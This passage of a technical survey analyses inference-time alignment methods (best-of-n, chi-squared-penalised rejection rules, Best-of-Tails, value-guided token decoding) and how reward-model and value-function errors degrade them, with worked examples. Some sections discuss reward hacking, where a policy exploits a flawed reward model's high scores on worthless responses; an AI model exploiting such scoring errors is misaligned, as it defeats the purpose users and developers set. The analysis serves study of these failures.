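The penalty works because, as the bracket shows, it grows faster than the policy's exposure to error as the policy moves further from the base model. Choosing β = ε/√C gives 2√C·ε, which is eight times the limit for any decoder. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.063. The rest of the proof shows that an estimated cutoff and rejection sampling preserve the rate. This case requires about 3,300 draws times an unspecified constant, far more than the n = 159 that minimizes the simplified bound for best-of-n.

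For a fixed β, the guarantee holds at every sufficiently large n. Huang and colleagues note in a footnote that performance may still fall as n grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but not below that level. The theorem doesn't cover two shortcuts in their experiments. They reused the same draws for both stages, and in at least one comparison they used best-of-n when the rule accepted nothing.

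The ideal value of the tuning parameter β depends on the ratio ε/√C, which is unknown. A β ten times too large or too small only triples the bound.

Sriraman and Block show that the rule can nevertheless do arbitrarily worse than the top-quantile rule in win rate. Here is their construction with illustrative numbers:

| Response | Base probability | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.5 | 0 |
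| Good | 9.9% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Bad | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The top-quantile rule with M = 10 returns the bad response 1% of the time, for a win-rate regret of 0.0095. The χ² rule weights responses by their scores, so it treats the bad response as far better than the good one. At its best β, it returns the bad response 9% of the time, for a regret of 0.087. The pairwise error is only 0.002, but the root-mean-square error is 0.55, so the theorem for InferenceTimePessimism gives no guarantee here.

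### Why χ² and not KL

Raising a response's probability from its base value p to a much larger q adds about q log(q/p) to the KL divergence and about q²/p to the χ² divergence. If q is 0.1, reducing p from one in 10,000 to one in a million less than doubles the KL term but multiplies the χ² term by 100. This matters because a small mean squared error, ε², still allows full-size errors on responses with a total probability of ε², and a KL penalty depends only weakly on how rare those responses are.

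Each penalty requires a different measure of error to be small. If the χ² divergence is bounded, a small mean squared error under the base model is enough to limit the error on the decoder's output. If the KL divergence is bounded instead, an exponential average of the error, such as the average of exp(error/β), must be small, and a few large errors can dominate that average.

For example, suppose 10% of responses are good, and the reward model correctly scores them 0.2. One response in 10,000 is worthless but scored 1, and the rest are correctly scored 0. Here ε is 0.01 and C is 10. The distribution tilted by exp(score/β) returns a good response at most 29% of the time, whatever β is, because a large β leaves too many ordinary responses, while a small β puts too much weight on the worthless responses scored 1. Its regret is therefore at least 0.14 out of a possible 0.2. Making the mistakes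 a hundred times rarer, which divides ε by ten, only reduces this minimum to 0.10. With a χ² penalty and β = 0.02, the policy returns good responses 99.5% of the time, and its regret is 0.001.

Huang and colleagues also mention that the χ² policy takes less computation to sample from. It makes no response more than about 1 + R_max/β times as likely as it is under the base model, so rejection sampling needs roughly that many draws. With a KL penalty, the ratio can approach exp(R_max/β). For β = 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 21 with the χ² penalty and about 485 million with the KL penalty.

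Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Correlated Proxies*, a paper on reward hacking in reinforcement learning. They assume only that the score and the true reward have correlation ρ > 0 under the base policy. Measure both in standard deviations. The score is then ρ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder, and χ² limits how much a policy can exploit the remainder:

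$$\text{gain in true reward}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(\text{gain in score}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With ρ = 0.9 and χ² = 9, any gain in score above 1.3 standard deviations guarantees a gain in true reward. Assuming a known correlation is more convenient than assuming a known ε, but estimating the correlation still requires true rewards.

Huang and colleagues include a factor of ½ in their definition of χ², while Laidlaw's group, Sriraman and Block, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* leave it out. A penalty weight of 0.1 in Huang's convention is therefore 0.05 in the other.

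### Soft best-of-n with an imperfect reward model

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* bounds the regret of soft best-of-n against the policy that always returns a truly best response. Let C be one over the base probability of the truly best responses, and Ĉ one over the base probability of the highest-scoring ones. The regret is then at most

$$\eta_\beta\big(\sqrt{\hat C}+\sqrt{C}\big)+R_{\max}\sqrt{2\log\Big(1+\frac{\hat C-1}{n}\Big)}+\beta\log C,$$

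$$\text{where}\quad\eta_\beta^2=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{(\hat r-r^*)^2/\beta}\big].$$

Here η_β is again the paper's family of error measures, which is close to the root-mean-square error for large β and to the largest single error for small β. The middle term falls to zero as n grows. The last term is the loss from not being greedy, and it follows from the shortfall identity for the tilted distribution. The best value of the tuning parameter β depends on C and on the whole distribution of the reward model's errors.

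As β goes to zero, the formula becomes a bound for ordinary best-of-n. The paper concludes that smoothing helps when the largest error is much bigger than the typical one and C is small. However, this conclusion comes from comparing two upper bounds, which can be too loose to guarantee anything. If only full-size mistakes get the top score, and their total probability is p, then √Ĉ is 1/√p and η_β is at least √p, so their product is at least 1 no matter how rare the mistakes are.

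The next table shows how often each rule actually returns a good response on three prompts. On each prompt, the reward model scores ordinary responses 0 but gives a score of 1 to one response in 10,000, which is worthless. The last three rows assume unlimited draws.

| Rule | 10% good, scored 0.999 | 1% good, scored 0.999 | 10% good, scored 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-66 | 99% | 48% | 99% |
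| Best-of-10,000 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Top-quantile, M = 10 | 99.9% | 10% | 99.9% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.0032 | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |
| Soft best-of-n, β = 0.05 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.01% |

The top-quantile rule fails on the middle prompt because it always keeps a tenth of the draws, however few of them are good. InferenceTimePessimism adapts because its cutoff is a score instead of a rank. But a score cutoff depends on the scale of the scores, so a developer who multiplies every score by ten has to change β too, while the top-quantile rule is unaffected. Soft best-of-n depends even more on the scale, as the last column shows.

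### Choosing the penalty from the scores

Hsu and colleagues try to choose the degree of caution separately for each prompt, using only the scores. Their rule, Best-of-Tails, replaces the KL penalty with the Tsallis divergence, a family with a parameter α that gives KL divergence as α approaches 1 and χ² at α = 2. The decoder draws n responses and returns one of them with probability proportional to

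$$\left[1+(\alpha-1)\frac{\hat r(y)}{\beta}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

To choose α, they model how densely the scores cluster near their maximum, which they set to 1. They assume that a score lies within u of the maximum with probability $u^{1/\kappa}$. With κ = 10, 79% of responses score above 0.9, and with κ = 0.1, one in ten billion does. They call a large κ a heavy tail, whereas in *Catastrophic Goodhart* heavy tails mean rare, extremely high scores with no upper limit.

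The paper expands an upper bound on regret for very large and very small κ. For large κ, the part of the bound that comes from the reward model's error is proportional to 1/(β + α − 1)². At β = 0.1, this part is 121 times smaller at α = 2 than near α = 1, so the paper recommends caution, meaning a larger α. For small κ, high scores are rare and exponential weights are better at picking them out, so α should be near 1. The choice matters less toward either limit, though, because changing α moves the bound by an amount of order 1/κ when κ is large and of order κ³ when it is small.

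In practice, the decoder estimates κ with the Hill estimator, a standard tool for the tails of distributions. It takes the K highest scores, with K about √n, and averages the logarithm of how much closer each is to 1 than the next score down the list, the (K+1)th. It then sets

$$\alpha=1+\frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0}.$$

If the five highest of 16 scores are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.92, the estimate is 1.28, and with κ₀ = 0.1 the decoder uses α = 1.93. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that this formula is a heuristic, that estimates are noisy below about 50 draws, and that estimates can be wrong when the scores form several clusters. In their main experiments κ₀ is the median estimate across prompts, so half the prompts get an α above 1.5 no matter how reliable the reward model is.

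The cautious end of the family is also weaker than InferenceTimePessimism. At α = 2, the weights are proportional to β plus the score, with no cutoff to remove low-scoring responses. Suppose 10% of responses are good and score 1, while the rest score 0.5. A good response gets at most twice the weight of one that scores 0.5, so at most 18% of the output is good. When β is 0.05 or less, InferenceTimePessimism returns only good responses in this example.

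Best-of-Tails still requires tuning β, κ₀ and K. The right amount of caution depends on whether the highest-scoring responses are good, and they can be good for one prompt and bad for another even when the scores are identical.

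## Token-by-token guidance with an exact value function

Every rule in the last two sections picks from finished responses, so it can return only what the base model generated in full. A decoder that steers token by token doesn't have this limit. With an exact value function, which scores how promising each partial text is, it can sample from the tilted distribution without discarding any finished responses. But papers define this function in several ways, and only one of them gives this result.

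### From whole texts to single tokens

Write $y_{\le t}$ for the first t tokens of a text, and let V be the average of exp(reward/β) over the ways in which the base model might complete them:

$$V(y_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\,\middle|\,y_{\le t}\right].$$

For an empty text this is the normalizing constant Z, and for a finished text it is simply $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The tilted distribution gives each response its base probability times $e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. Adding this up over all completions of a prefix gives the prefix's own probability:

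$$\pi_\beta(y_{\le t})=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\le t})\,V(y_{\le t})}{Z}.$$

Now divide by the same expression for the prefix that is one token shorter:

$$\pi_\beta(y_t\mid y_{<t})=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,\frac{V(y_{\le t})}{V(y_{<t})}.$$

At each step, the decoder multiplies each candidate token's base probability by the exact value function V, evaluated on the text with that token added, then renormalizes and samples. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a short proof that the finished text follows the tilted distribution exactly.

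The ratios telescope along a text, so that

$$\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}=\frac{r(y)}{\beta}-\log Z.$$

*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) calls this identity standard and interprets each term as how much one token raises the value, in units of β. It warns that an arbitrary token scorer may not satisfy the identity.

In a small example with β = 0.1, the base model begins with token A or token B, each with probability one half. After A, the reward is always 0.5. After B, one more token makes the reward 1 or 0 with equal probability. Then V is $e^5$, about 148, after A and $(e^{10}+1)/2$, about 11,014, after B. The decoder therefore picks B 98.7% of the time, and after B it almost always picks the token that gives reward 1. For B followed by that token, the two log-ratios are 0.68 and 0.69, and their sum, 1.37, equals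 10 − log Z.

The derivation assumes that the decoder chooses everything that follows the prompt. Suppose B calls an external tool that returns a result worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. The decoder can't influence the result, so B is worth only 0.5, the same as A, and the formula above overrates it. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly requires that the text so far and the chosen token fully determine the next state. Ordinary text generation satisfies this condition, but an agent acting in an unpredictable environment doesn't.

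V is also exact only for the reward it averages. If a reward model scores bad responses highest, its exact value function steers the decoder toward them.

### Two tries per token instead of 2^H texts

Rejection sampling on whole texts gives the same distribution. The number of texts it needs is roughly the sequence-level coefficient, which is the earlier worst-case coverage coefficient with the tilted distribution as the comparator. If the decoder instead uses rejection sampling for each token, the number of tries per step depends on the token-level coefficient, the largest ratio of tilted to base probability for any next token after any prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the total number of tries is then about the horizon H times the token-level coefficient, up to logarithmic factors.

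Token-by-token guidance can require generating exponentially fewer tokens than whole-text sampling. Suppose the base model generates H tokens, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the text of all 1s passes a test. The same derivation works for pass/fail conditions, with V as the probability that the base model will go on to pass. V doubles with every correct token, so the decoder needs two tries per step on average. For H = 30, it generates about 60 tokens in total, while whole-text sampling needs about a billion texts.

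The saving depends on how the difficulty is spread over the text. In the earlier test with the letter "e", about one response in 1,700 qualified. If that difficulty were spread evenly over the 32 tokens, each token would take only 1.26 tries. If it all fell on a single token with a base probability of one in 1,700, that step would take 1,700 tries. The decoder would still save some work, because each try would generate one token rather than a whole response.

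The token-level coefficient can exceed the sequence-level one, although Rohatgi's group states that it never does. Suppose A and B are equally likely first tokens, every text that starts with A passes, and only one in 1,000 texts that start with B does. Sampling whole texts takes about two draws to find one that passes, but after B, guidance makes the one good continuation 1,000 times as likely as it is under the base model. The effect is small because an exact decoder starts with B only about once in 1,000 texts. If the decoder adjusts its rejection rule to each prefix, the average number of tries at any step never exceeds the sequence-level coefficient.

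A decoder can avoid rejection by evaluating V for every token in the vocabulary, which is practical for a small alphabet. The model in the letter "e" test has a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, so writing 32 tokens this way would take almost five million evaluations. For large vocabularies, Rohatgi's group instead drew 32 candidate tokens at each step and sampled among them in proportion to their values, which is only approximately correct.

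This analysis leaves out the computation needed to obtain V, which is usually intractable to compute exactly. Decoding with the exact value function takes little computation because the search was already done when V was computed. In the example with 30 binary steps, V after a correct first token is 2⁻²⁹, so it would take hundreds of millions of sampled completions to distinguish it from zero.

### Three quantities called the value

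Papers on guided decoding use at least three different scores for a partial text:

- The average value is the expected reward if the base model finishes the text. The prefix scorer of Mudgal and colleagues predicts this.
- The soft value is β log V. Zhou's group uses this one, and it gives the tilted distribution.
- The best-case value is the highest reward that any completion could earn, with no penalty for leaving the base model. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, define their ideal decoder with it.

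All three papers write their quantity with a star, the usual sign for an optimal value, which makes them easy to confuse. All three decoders also have the same form: multiply the base probability by exp(value/β) and renormalize. (Zhou's group writes η for β, and *Transfer Q* writes α for the weight used at each token.)

The average value is never above the soft value, and the soft value is never above the best-case value. For a large β the soft value approaches the average, and for a small β it approaches the best case. When β is large compared with the spread of rewards, the soft value is close to

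$$\text{average reward}+\frac{\text{variance of the reward}}{2\beta},$$

and the two sides are equal if the rewards are normally distributed. Average-value guidance leaves out the variance. This does no harm if every candidate token leaves the same amount of uncertainty, since a constant cancels when the decoder renormalizes. But variance is valuable to a decoder that can still choose among the outcomes later.

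In the example with A and B, both tokens have an average value of 0.5, so average-value guidance leaves the choice at 50/50. The soft value of B, however, is 0.93. The next table shows how often each kind of guidance picks B as the reward of 1 after B becomes rarer, with β = 0.1 and the sure reward of 0.5 after A unchanged.

| Chance of reward 1 after B, under the base model | Average value | Soft value | Best-case value |
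|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 20 | 1.1% | 88% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 13% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Average-value guidance steers away from B too early, and best-case guidance never steers away from it, even in the last row. All three scores agree on finished texts, so after B every decoder multiplies the base probability of the good token by $e^{10}$, which raises it from one in a million to only 2%. Best-case guidance therefore gets an average reward of 0.025, a tenth of the base model's 0.25. Its score assumes that the decoder will reach the best ending however unlikely that ending is under the base model. For real text, the best-case value also provides little guidance early on, because almost any opening words can still lead to an excellent response and the value is nearly the same for every token.

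Zhou's group prove that average-value guidance can go badly wrong even as β approaches zero. In their example, the first branch always gives a reward of 0.1, while the second gives the base model a reward of 1 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. Average-value guidance chooses the first branch, while the tilted distribution concentrates on the reward of 1. They also state that the tilted distribution's divergence from the base model approaches log(1/p), where p is the base model's probability of taking the second branch. This omits the divergence from selecting the 5% outcome within that branch, which adds log 20, or about 3 nats. With that term included, average-value guidance can still diverge further than the tilted distribution and get less reward, as they conclude, but only if the base model takes the first branch less than a twentieth as often as the second.

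When every answer is simply right or wrong, the average value is the probability p of a right answer, and it contains all the information needed:

$$V=1+p\,\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big).$$

Average-value and soft-value guidance then rank the candidate tokens in the same order but favor the better ones by different amounts. With β = 0.1, suppose one token leads to success 2% of the time and another 1%. Soft-value guidance, the exact rule, favors the better token by a factor of 2.0, and average-value guidance by only 1.1. If the probabilities are 90% and 80%, the exact factor is 1.1 and the average-value factor is 2.7. So average-value guidance pushes too weakly on hard problems and too strongly on easy ones. Changing the formula could fix this without retraining the scorer. For other kinds of reward, the average isn't enough to recover V. Zhou and colleagues therefore train their network to predict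 the whole distribution of rewards, which also lets them change β without retraining.

Even with the exact soft value, the decoder has to sample rather than always take the highest-valued token. In the row with one chance in 1,000, A has a higher soft value than B, so a greedy decoder always picks A and earns 0.5. A decoder that samples picks B 13% of the time and earns 0.56 on average. Rohatgi et al. give a similar example in which greedy decoding earns 0.5 and sampling earns about 0.67.

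### What the Controlled Decoding theorem proves

Let Q be the average value. At each position, Mudgal and colleagues look for the next-token distribution π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[Q(y_{<t}z)\big]-Q(y_{<t})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big).$$

They prove that the unique maximizer has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid y_{<t})\,e^{Q(y_{<t}z)/\beta}$. This follows from the shortfall identity in the first section, with one token in place of a whole response and Q in place of the reward.

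The theorem is correct, but the abstract's claim that the method provably samples from a solution to "the RL objective" is easy to misread. That objective covers one token at a time and values each token as if the base model would write the rest, although the decoder will steer the rest too. In the example with A and B, controlled decoding solves this objective at both positions but scores 0.715 on the objective for whole texts, compared with 0.863 for the tilted distribution. Mudgal's group notes that the token-level formulation is more restrictive than the usual one. The group also notes that comparing methods by their divergence over whole texts, as it does, favors training methods that optimize the tradeoff between reward and that divergence.

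Although controlled decoding isn't optimal for whole texts, an exact average value does give it a useful guarantee. Follow Q along a text that the decoder writes. It starts at the base model's average reward and ends at the reward of the finished text, so the expected changes add up to the decoder's gain over the base model. At each position, copying the base model would score exactly zero on the per-token objective, and the maximizer scores at least that. So each expected change is at least β times the divergence at that position, and those divergences add up to the divergence of the whole text:

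$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]\;\ge\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

With an exact average value, controlled decoding therefore has an average reward at least as high as the base model's, even after the penalty is subtracted. The same is true of the tilted distribution, because it maximizes an objective on which the base model's score is its average reward. Best-case guidance lacks this guarantee, as the last row of the table shows.

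A violation of this inequality can also show that a value function is inexact. With β = 0.1, a gain of 2.8 percentage points in accuracy allows a divergence of at most 0.28 nats. Zhou and colleagues report a gain of that size for their soft-value decoder on a mathematics benchmark, but with a divergence of 8.7. Their sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens, which may explain part of the excess, but I doubt it explains a factor of 30.

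### The Transfer Q theorem, term by term

*Transfer Q* starts from a model already trained on the target reward. Its theorem assumes that this aligned model is exactly the tilted distribution $\pi_\beta$. The decoder scores each candidate token by the average reward of the aligned model's completions after that token, then reweights the aligned model's probabilities by exp(score/α). This is controlled decoding with the aligned model in place of the base model.

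The score is the expected reward under the tilted distribution, without subtracting the penalty for tilting. It differs from all three values above and lies between the soft value and the best case. For token B in the example, the score is almost exactly 1, while the soft value is 0.93.

If $\pi_{\mathrm{alg}}$ is the resulting decoder and $\rho^*$ is a policy with the highest possible average reward, the theorem says that

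$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{alg}}}[r]\;\le\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\alpha h.$$

The comparator on the left has no penalty for diverging from the base model. It always returns a top-scoring response, so it is much harder to match than the tilted distribution.

The term β KL(ρ*‖π_ref) bounds how far the aligned model falls short of that comparator. The aligned model maximizes reward minus β times its divergence from the base model, so the comparator can't beat it by more than β times the comparator's own divergence. If top-scoring responses make up a tenth of the base model's output, this term is β log 10, or 0.23 for β = 0.1. If the only top-scoring response has base probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the term is 23 for the same β, which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

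The last term tightens the bound to reflect what the decoder adds to the aligned model. The paper defines h as the sum of the expected per-token divergences between the decoder and the aligned model, which equals their divergence over the whole text. The term follows from the same argument as the guarantee for controlled decoding, with α in place of β.

The theorem assumes a perfect value estimate, so its bound has no term for errors in the scores. The bound is still above zero because the aligned model sometimes returns responses that don't score highest. It vanishes only as β goes to zero, where the aligned model returns only top-scoring responses and decoding can't improve on it. In the example with A and B and α = β = 0.1, the bound is 0.137, while the actual shortfall is 0.00005.

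In practice, the algorithm scores ten candidate tokens per step, estimating each score from a single sampled continuation. The paper acknowledges that its analysis ignores sampling error and says that adding it would be standard. The theorem covers only aligned models trained on the target reward. When the available model was trained on a different reward, the paper corrects for the mismatch by reweighting but gives no bound for this case.

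A further part of the theorem limits drift. For rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$ and texts of at most T tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{alg}}\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\left(\frac1\beta+\frac T\alpha\right)r_{\max}.$$

With α = β = 1, T = 2,048 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 2,049 nats. The factor T is unnecessary, because the decoder's gain over the aligned model is at least αh and at most $r_{\max}$, so h is at most $r_{\max}/\alpha$ however long the text is. The aligned model makes no response more than $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ times as likely as the base model does. Together, these two limits give a bound of $(1/\beta+1/\alpha)\,r_{\max}$, which is 2 nats in the same case.

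### Switching between models

*Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to several aligned models, each trained on its own hidden reward. At each position, the decoder considers candidate tokens from every model and picks the one with the highest score. A token's score is the average target reward if the model that proposed it finished the text, minus α times that model's divergence from the base model at that position.

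The comparator is the optimal policy for the target reward, here written $\rho^*$. From any point in a text, the theorem bounds the decoder's shortfall by

$$\min_j\Big\{\delta_j+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_j\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\delta_j$ is the largest difference between the target reward and model j's own reward over all continuations. The divergence inside the braces covers only the next token, and the one outside covers the rest of the text. Since $\delta_j$ is a worst case, a single odd continuation on which the two rewards disagree can make it large.

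This bound also assumes exact scores, and it doesn't vanish either. Even if one of the models was trained on exactly the target reward, so that its δ is zero, both divergence terms remain. In the example with A and B, with α = β = 0.1 and the tilted distribution as the only model, the bound at the first token is 0.20. The decoder's actual shortfall is zero, because it always picks B and then the token that earns 1.

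The proof also establishes less than the theorem states. It replaces one reward with the other twice, and each replacement adds an error of $\delta_j$, so it supports 2δ where the theorem has δ. It also assumes that the switching decoder's penalized score is at least as high as that of each individual model. This can fail because the decoder chooses tokens deterministically, which can put it far from the base model. If the only available model is the base model itself and two tokens are almost equally good, the decoder gains almost nothing by always choosing the better one, but it incurs a penalty that the base model doesn't.

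## How value-function errors grow with length

Token-by-token guidance samples from the tilted distribution only if the value function V is exact. Developers train a network $\hat V$ to approximate V, usually by sampling completions from the base model, scoring them and fitting the network to the scores. Even careful estimates have errors. If half of all completions succeed, an estimate from 100 of them typically has a relative error of about 10%. The decoder uses $\hat V$ to choose every token, so such errors can affect 1,000 choices in a 1,000-token text.

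### Adding up the steps

The log-ratio between two policies is a sum over tokens. Averaging it over texts from the decoder $\hat\pi$ gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\hat\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\beta(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

By the shortfall identity, the decoder's regret on the KL-penalized objective equals β times this total. The averages are over prefixes that the decoder generates, which may be rare in the base-model samples used to train $\hat V$.

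If $\hat V$ is always between V/κ and κV, the ratio $\hat V/V$ changes a token's probability by a factor of at most κ, and renormalizing changes it by at most another κ. Each step therefore adds at most 2 log κ to the divergence. Rohatgi and colleagues use this argument to bound the regret by 2βH log κ for a decoder that evaluates every token in the vocabulary. With κ = 1.1 and H = 1,000, the bound on the divergence is 191 nats.

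This is very loose when errors are small, because the positive and negative log-ratios at each step mostly cancel. The decoder's next-token distribution is the target's, tilted by $\hat V/V$, and the logarithm of that ratio varies over a range of at most 2 log κ. The argument behind Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded variables, then gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\;\le\;\frac{H(\log\kappa)^2}{2}.$$

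With the same numbers, this bound is 4.5 nats. Halving a small error cuts the bound to about a quarter, but the bound still grows in proportion to the length.

### A slight preference for one token

An example from Rohatgi's group shows that the growth is real and not just a weakness of the proof. The base model writes H tokens, each a, b or c with equal probability, and a text passes if it contains no c. The exact value of a prefix without c is 2/3 raised to the number of tokens still to come. Under the target distribution, each token is therefore a or b with equal probability.

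If $\hat V$ is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest token is $a$, and exact otherwise, the decoder picks $a$ with probability (1+ε)/(2+ε), which is 52.4% for ε = 0.1. In a text of 1,000 tokens, $a$ appears about 524 times on average instead of 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. The total variation distance between the decoder's distribution and the target is 0.55, so someone who sees one text can guess which distribution it came from with 77% accuracy.

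| Length H | Expected extra uses of a | Standard deviation | Total variation distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 1.6 | 0.06 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 5 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 16 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 238 | 50 | 0.98 | 11 |

The expected surplus grows in proportion to H, while the random variation grows only like √H. Total variation distance therefore grows like ε√H until it approaches its maximum of 1. Keeping it below 0.05 at 1,000 tokens would require ε to be under about 0.8%.

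$\hat V$ can also overrate *a* after some prefixes and *b* after others. Counting letters then no longer reveals the error, but both distances stay exactly the same.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two ways to bound such a drift for a model that changes during training. The first adds up the total variation distances of the steps. Each is 0.024 here, so the sum at 1,000 tokens is 24, which is useless because total variation can't exceed 1. The second adds up the KL divergences and applies Pinsker's inequality, by which total variation is at most √(KL/2). This gives 0.75, reasonably close to the true value of 0.55.

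The decoder's texts all still pass, since $\hat V$ is zero for any prefix that contains a c, but they are less varied than the target's. At 10,000 tokens, about half of the target's output consists of texts in which at most half the tokens are a, and the decoder makes each of these texts at least 85,000 times less likely than the target does. This is harmless if a user needs only one text that passes, but serious if they want a representative set of test cases for a program.

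Rohatgi and colleagues also adapt the example to the KL-penalized objective, with an error of $\varepsilon_Q$ in the soft value β log V. They state that regret is at least of order min(ε_Q, β)·H, but in the proof they drop the negative terms of a KL divergence. For ε_Q = β/10, after a text that already contains c, they give a lower bound of 0.022 on the divergence per step, but its actual value is 0.0011. Regret grows linearly with length, as they conclude, but for small errors it is proportional to the square of the error.

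### Guidance that arrives one step late

A value function can also be useless to the decoder even when it has no random error. In another example from Rohatgi's group, the base model generates H bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The reward is the fraction of 1s, and β = 1/H. Under the tilted distribution, each bit is 1 with probability e/(1+e), or about 73%.

Let the learned function rate each prefix with the exact value of the prefix one token shorter:

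$$\hat V(y_{\le t})=V(y_{<t}).$$

This value estimate is never off by more than a factor of 1.86, but it rates both candidates for the next token equally, so the decoder copies the base model. The average reward is 0.50 instead of 0.73, and the regret on the penalized objective is 0.12 at every length. The decoder's divergence from the target is 0.12 nats per token, or 120 nats for a text of 1,000 tokens.

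Unlike the slight preference for a, this error lowers the reward. The value function reflects whether a token was good only after the decoder has added it, which is why some algorithms go back and erase tokens.

Delays of this kind seem plausible to me in reasoning tasks, where a bad step in a proof may become obvious only when the next line fails to follow. Rohatgi and colleagues designed a task to produce such delays through training. At many positions, the exact value depends on the parity of earlier bits (whether their sum is odd or even), which is known to be hard for neural networks to learn. Other positions reveal the latest parity, so a trained network can rate the text correctly there.

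### When errors do not accumulate

Errors stop accumulating if $\hat V$ is the exact value function of some other reward. This is the case when the value of every prefix equals the average value after one more token from the base model:

$$\hat V(y_{<t})=\sum_{z}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid y_{<t})\,\hat V(y_{<t}z).$$

A function with this property is called consistent. With a consistent function, the decoder samples exactly from the base model tilted by the values $\hat V$ gives to finished texts. If those values are within a factor κ of the correct ones, no text's probability is off by more than a factor of κ², however long the text is. For κ = 1.1, Rohatgi's group proves a total variation bound of 0.44 for consistent functions, up to sampling error. Their general bound, $H\sqrt{2\log\kappa}$, is 437 at 1,000 tokens. Applying the Hoeffding argument once to the whole text lowers the bound for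 consistent functions from 0.44 to 0.05. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) applies the same fact to scores of whole texts, where a bounded error in the logarithm of the score changes the tilted distribution only slightly.

The function that gives slightly higher values to a is not consistent. At any prefix without c, its value is either 1 or 1.1 times the exact value, but the average of its values over the next token is 1.05 times the exact value. If a consistent function favored a by 10% at every step, those differences would multiply over the length of the text. A text of 1,000 a's would get about 10⁴¹ times the value of a text of 1,000 b's, so the function could not be within 10% of the correct value everywhere.

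One way to guarantee consistency is to derive the value function from a second, fine-tuned model $\tilde\pi$, by multiplying the value at each token by

$$\frac{\tilde\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

The equation above then holds automatically because the fine-tuned model's probabilities sum to 1. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (2024) calls a value function based on such log-ratios implicit and a separately trained scorer of prefixes explicit. Rohatgi and colleagues think consistency explains why implicit functions have seemed to guide individual tokens better in experiments.

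That may be right, but the theorem rests on a strong assumption. Guiding the base model with an exact implicit value function reproduces the fine-tuned model. Suppose that model writes a 52.4% of the time and b the rest. Its value function is perfectly consistent, but the distribution is as far from the target as before. The theorem doesn't help, because κ must now bound the error on whole texts, which is a factor of about 10²⁰ for 1,000 a's. Consistency keeps errors at intermediate prefixes from adding to the error on finished texts, but the error on finished texts can still grow with length.

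Regression fits an explicit value function's score for each prefix to sampled outcomes, but the usual loss doesn't tie that score to the scores one token later, so they may be inconsistent. With infinite data and a flexible enough network, the scores would all be correct and therefore consistent, but real training has neither. In *TDRM*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) report that existing reward models often lack consistency over time.

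*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) encourages consistency by adding two penalties to ordinary reward-model training. One pulls the score of each prefix toward the score of the finished response, and the other pulls it toward the score one token later. The first penalty alone is smallest when every prefix's score equals the average final score of its continuations. The trained scores matched that average only approximately, and less well for short prefixes. They also average the reward over continuations like those in the training data. If a decoder uses exp(score/β) as its value function, that function is generally inconsistent even when the averages are perfect, because exponentiating an average generally gives a different result from averaging the exponentials.

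Zhu and Lu (2026) measure the inconsistency directly, as the Bellman error. In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, they show that an error of order 1/H is small enough for efficient guidance by resampling.

### Searching for the highest value

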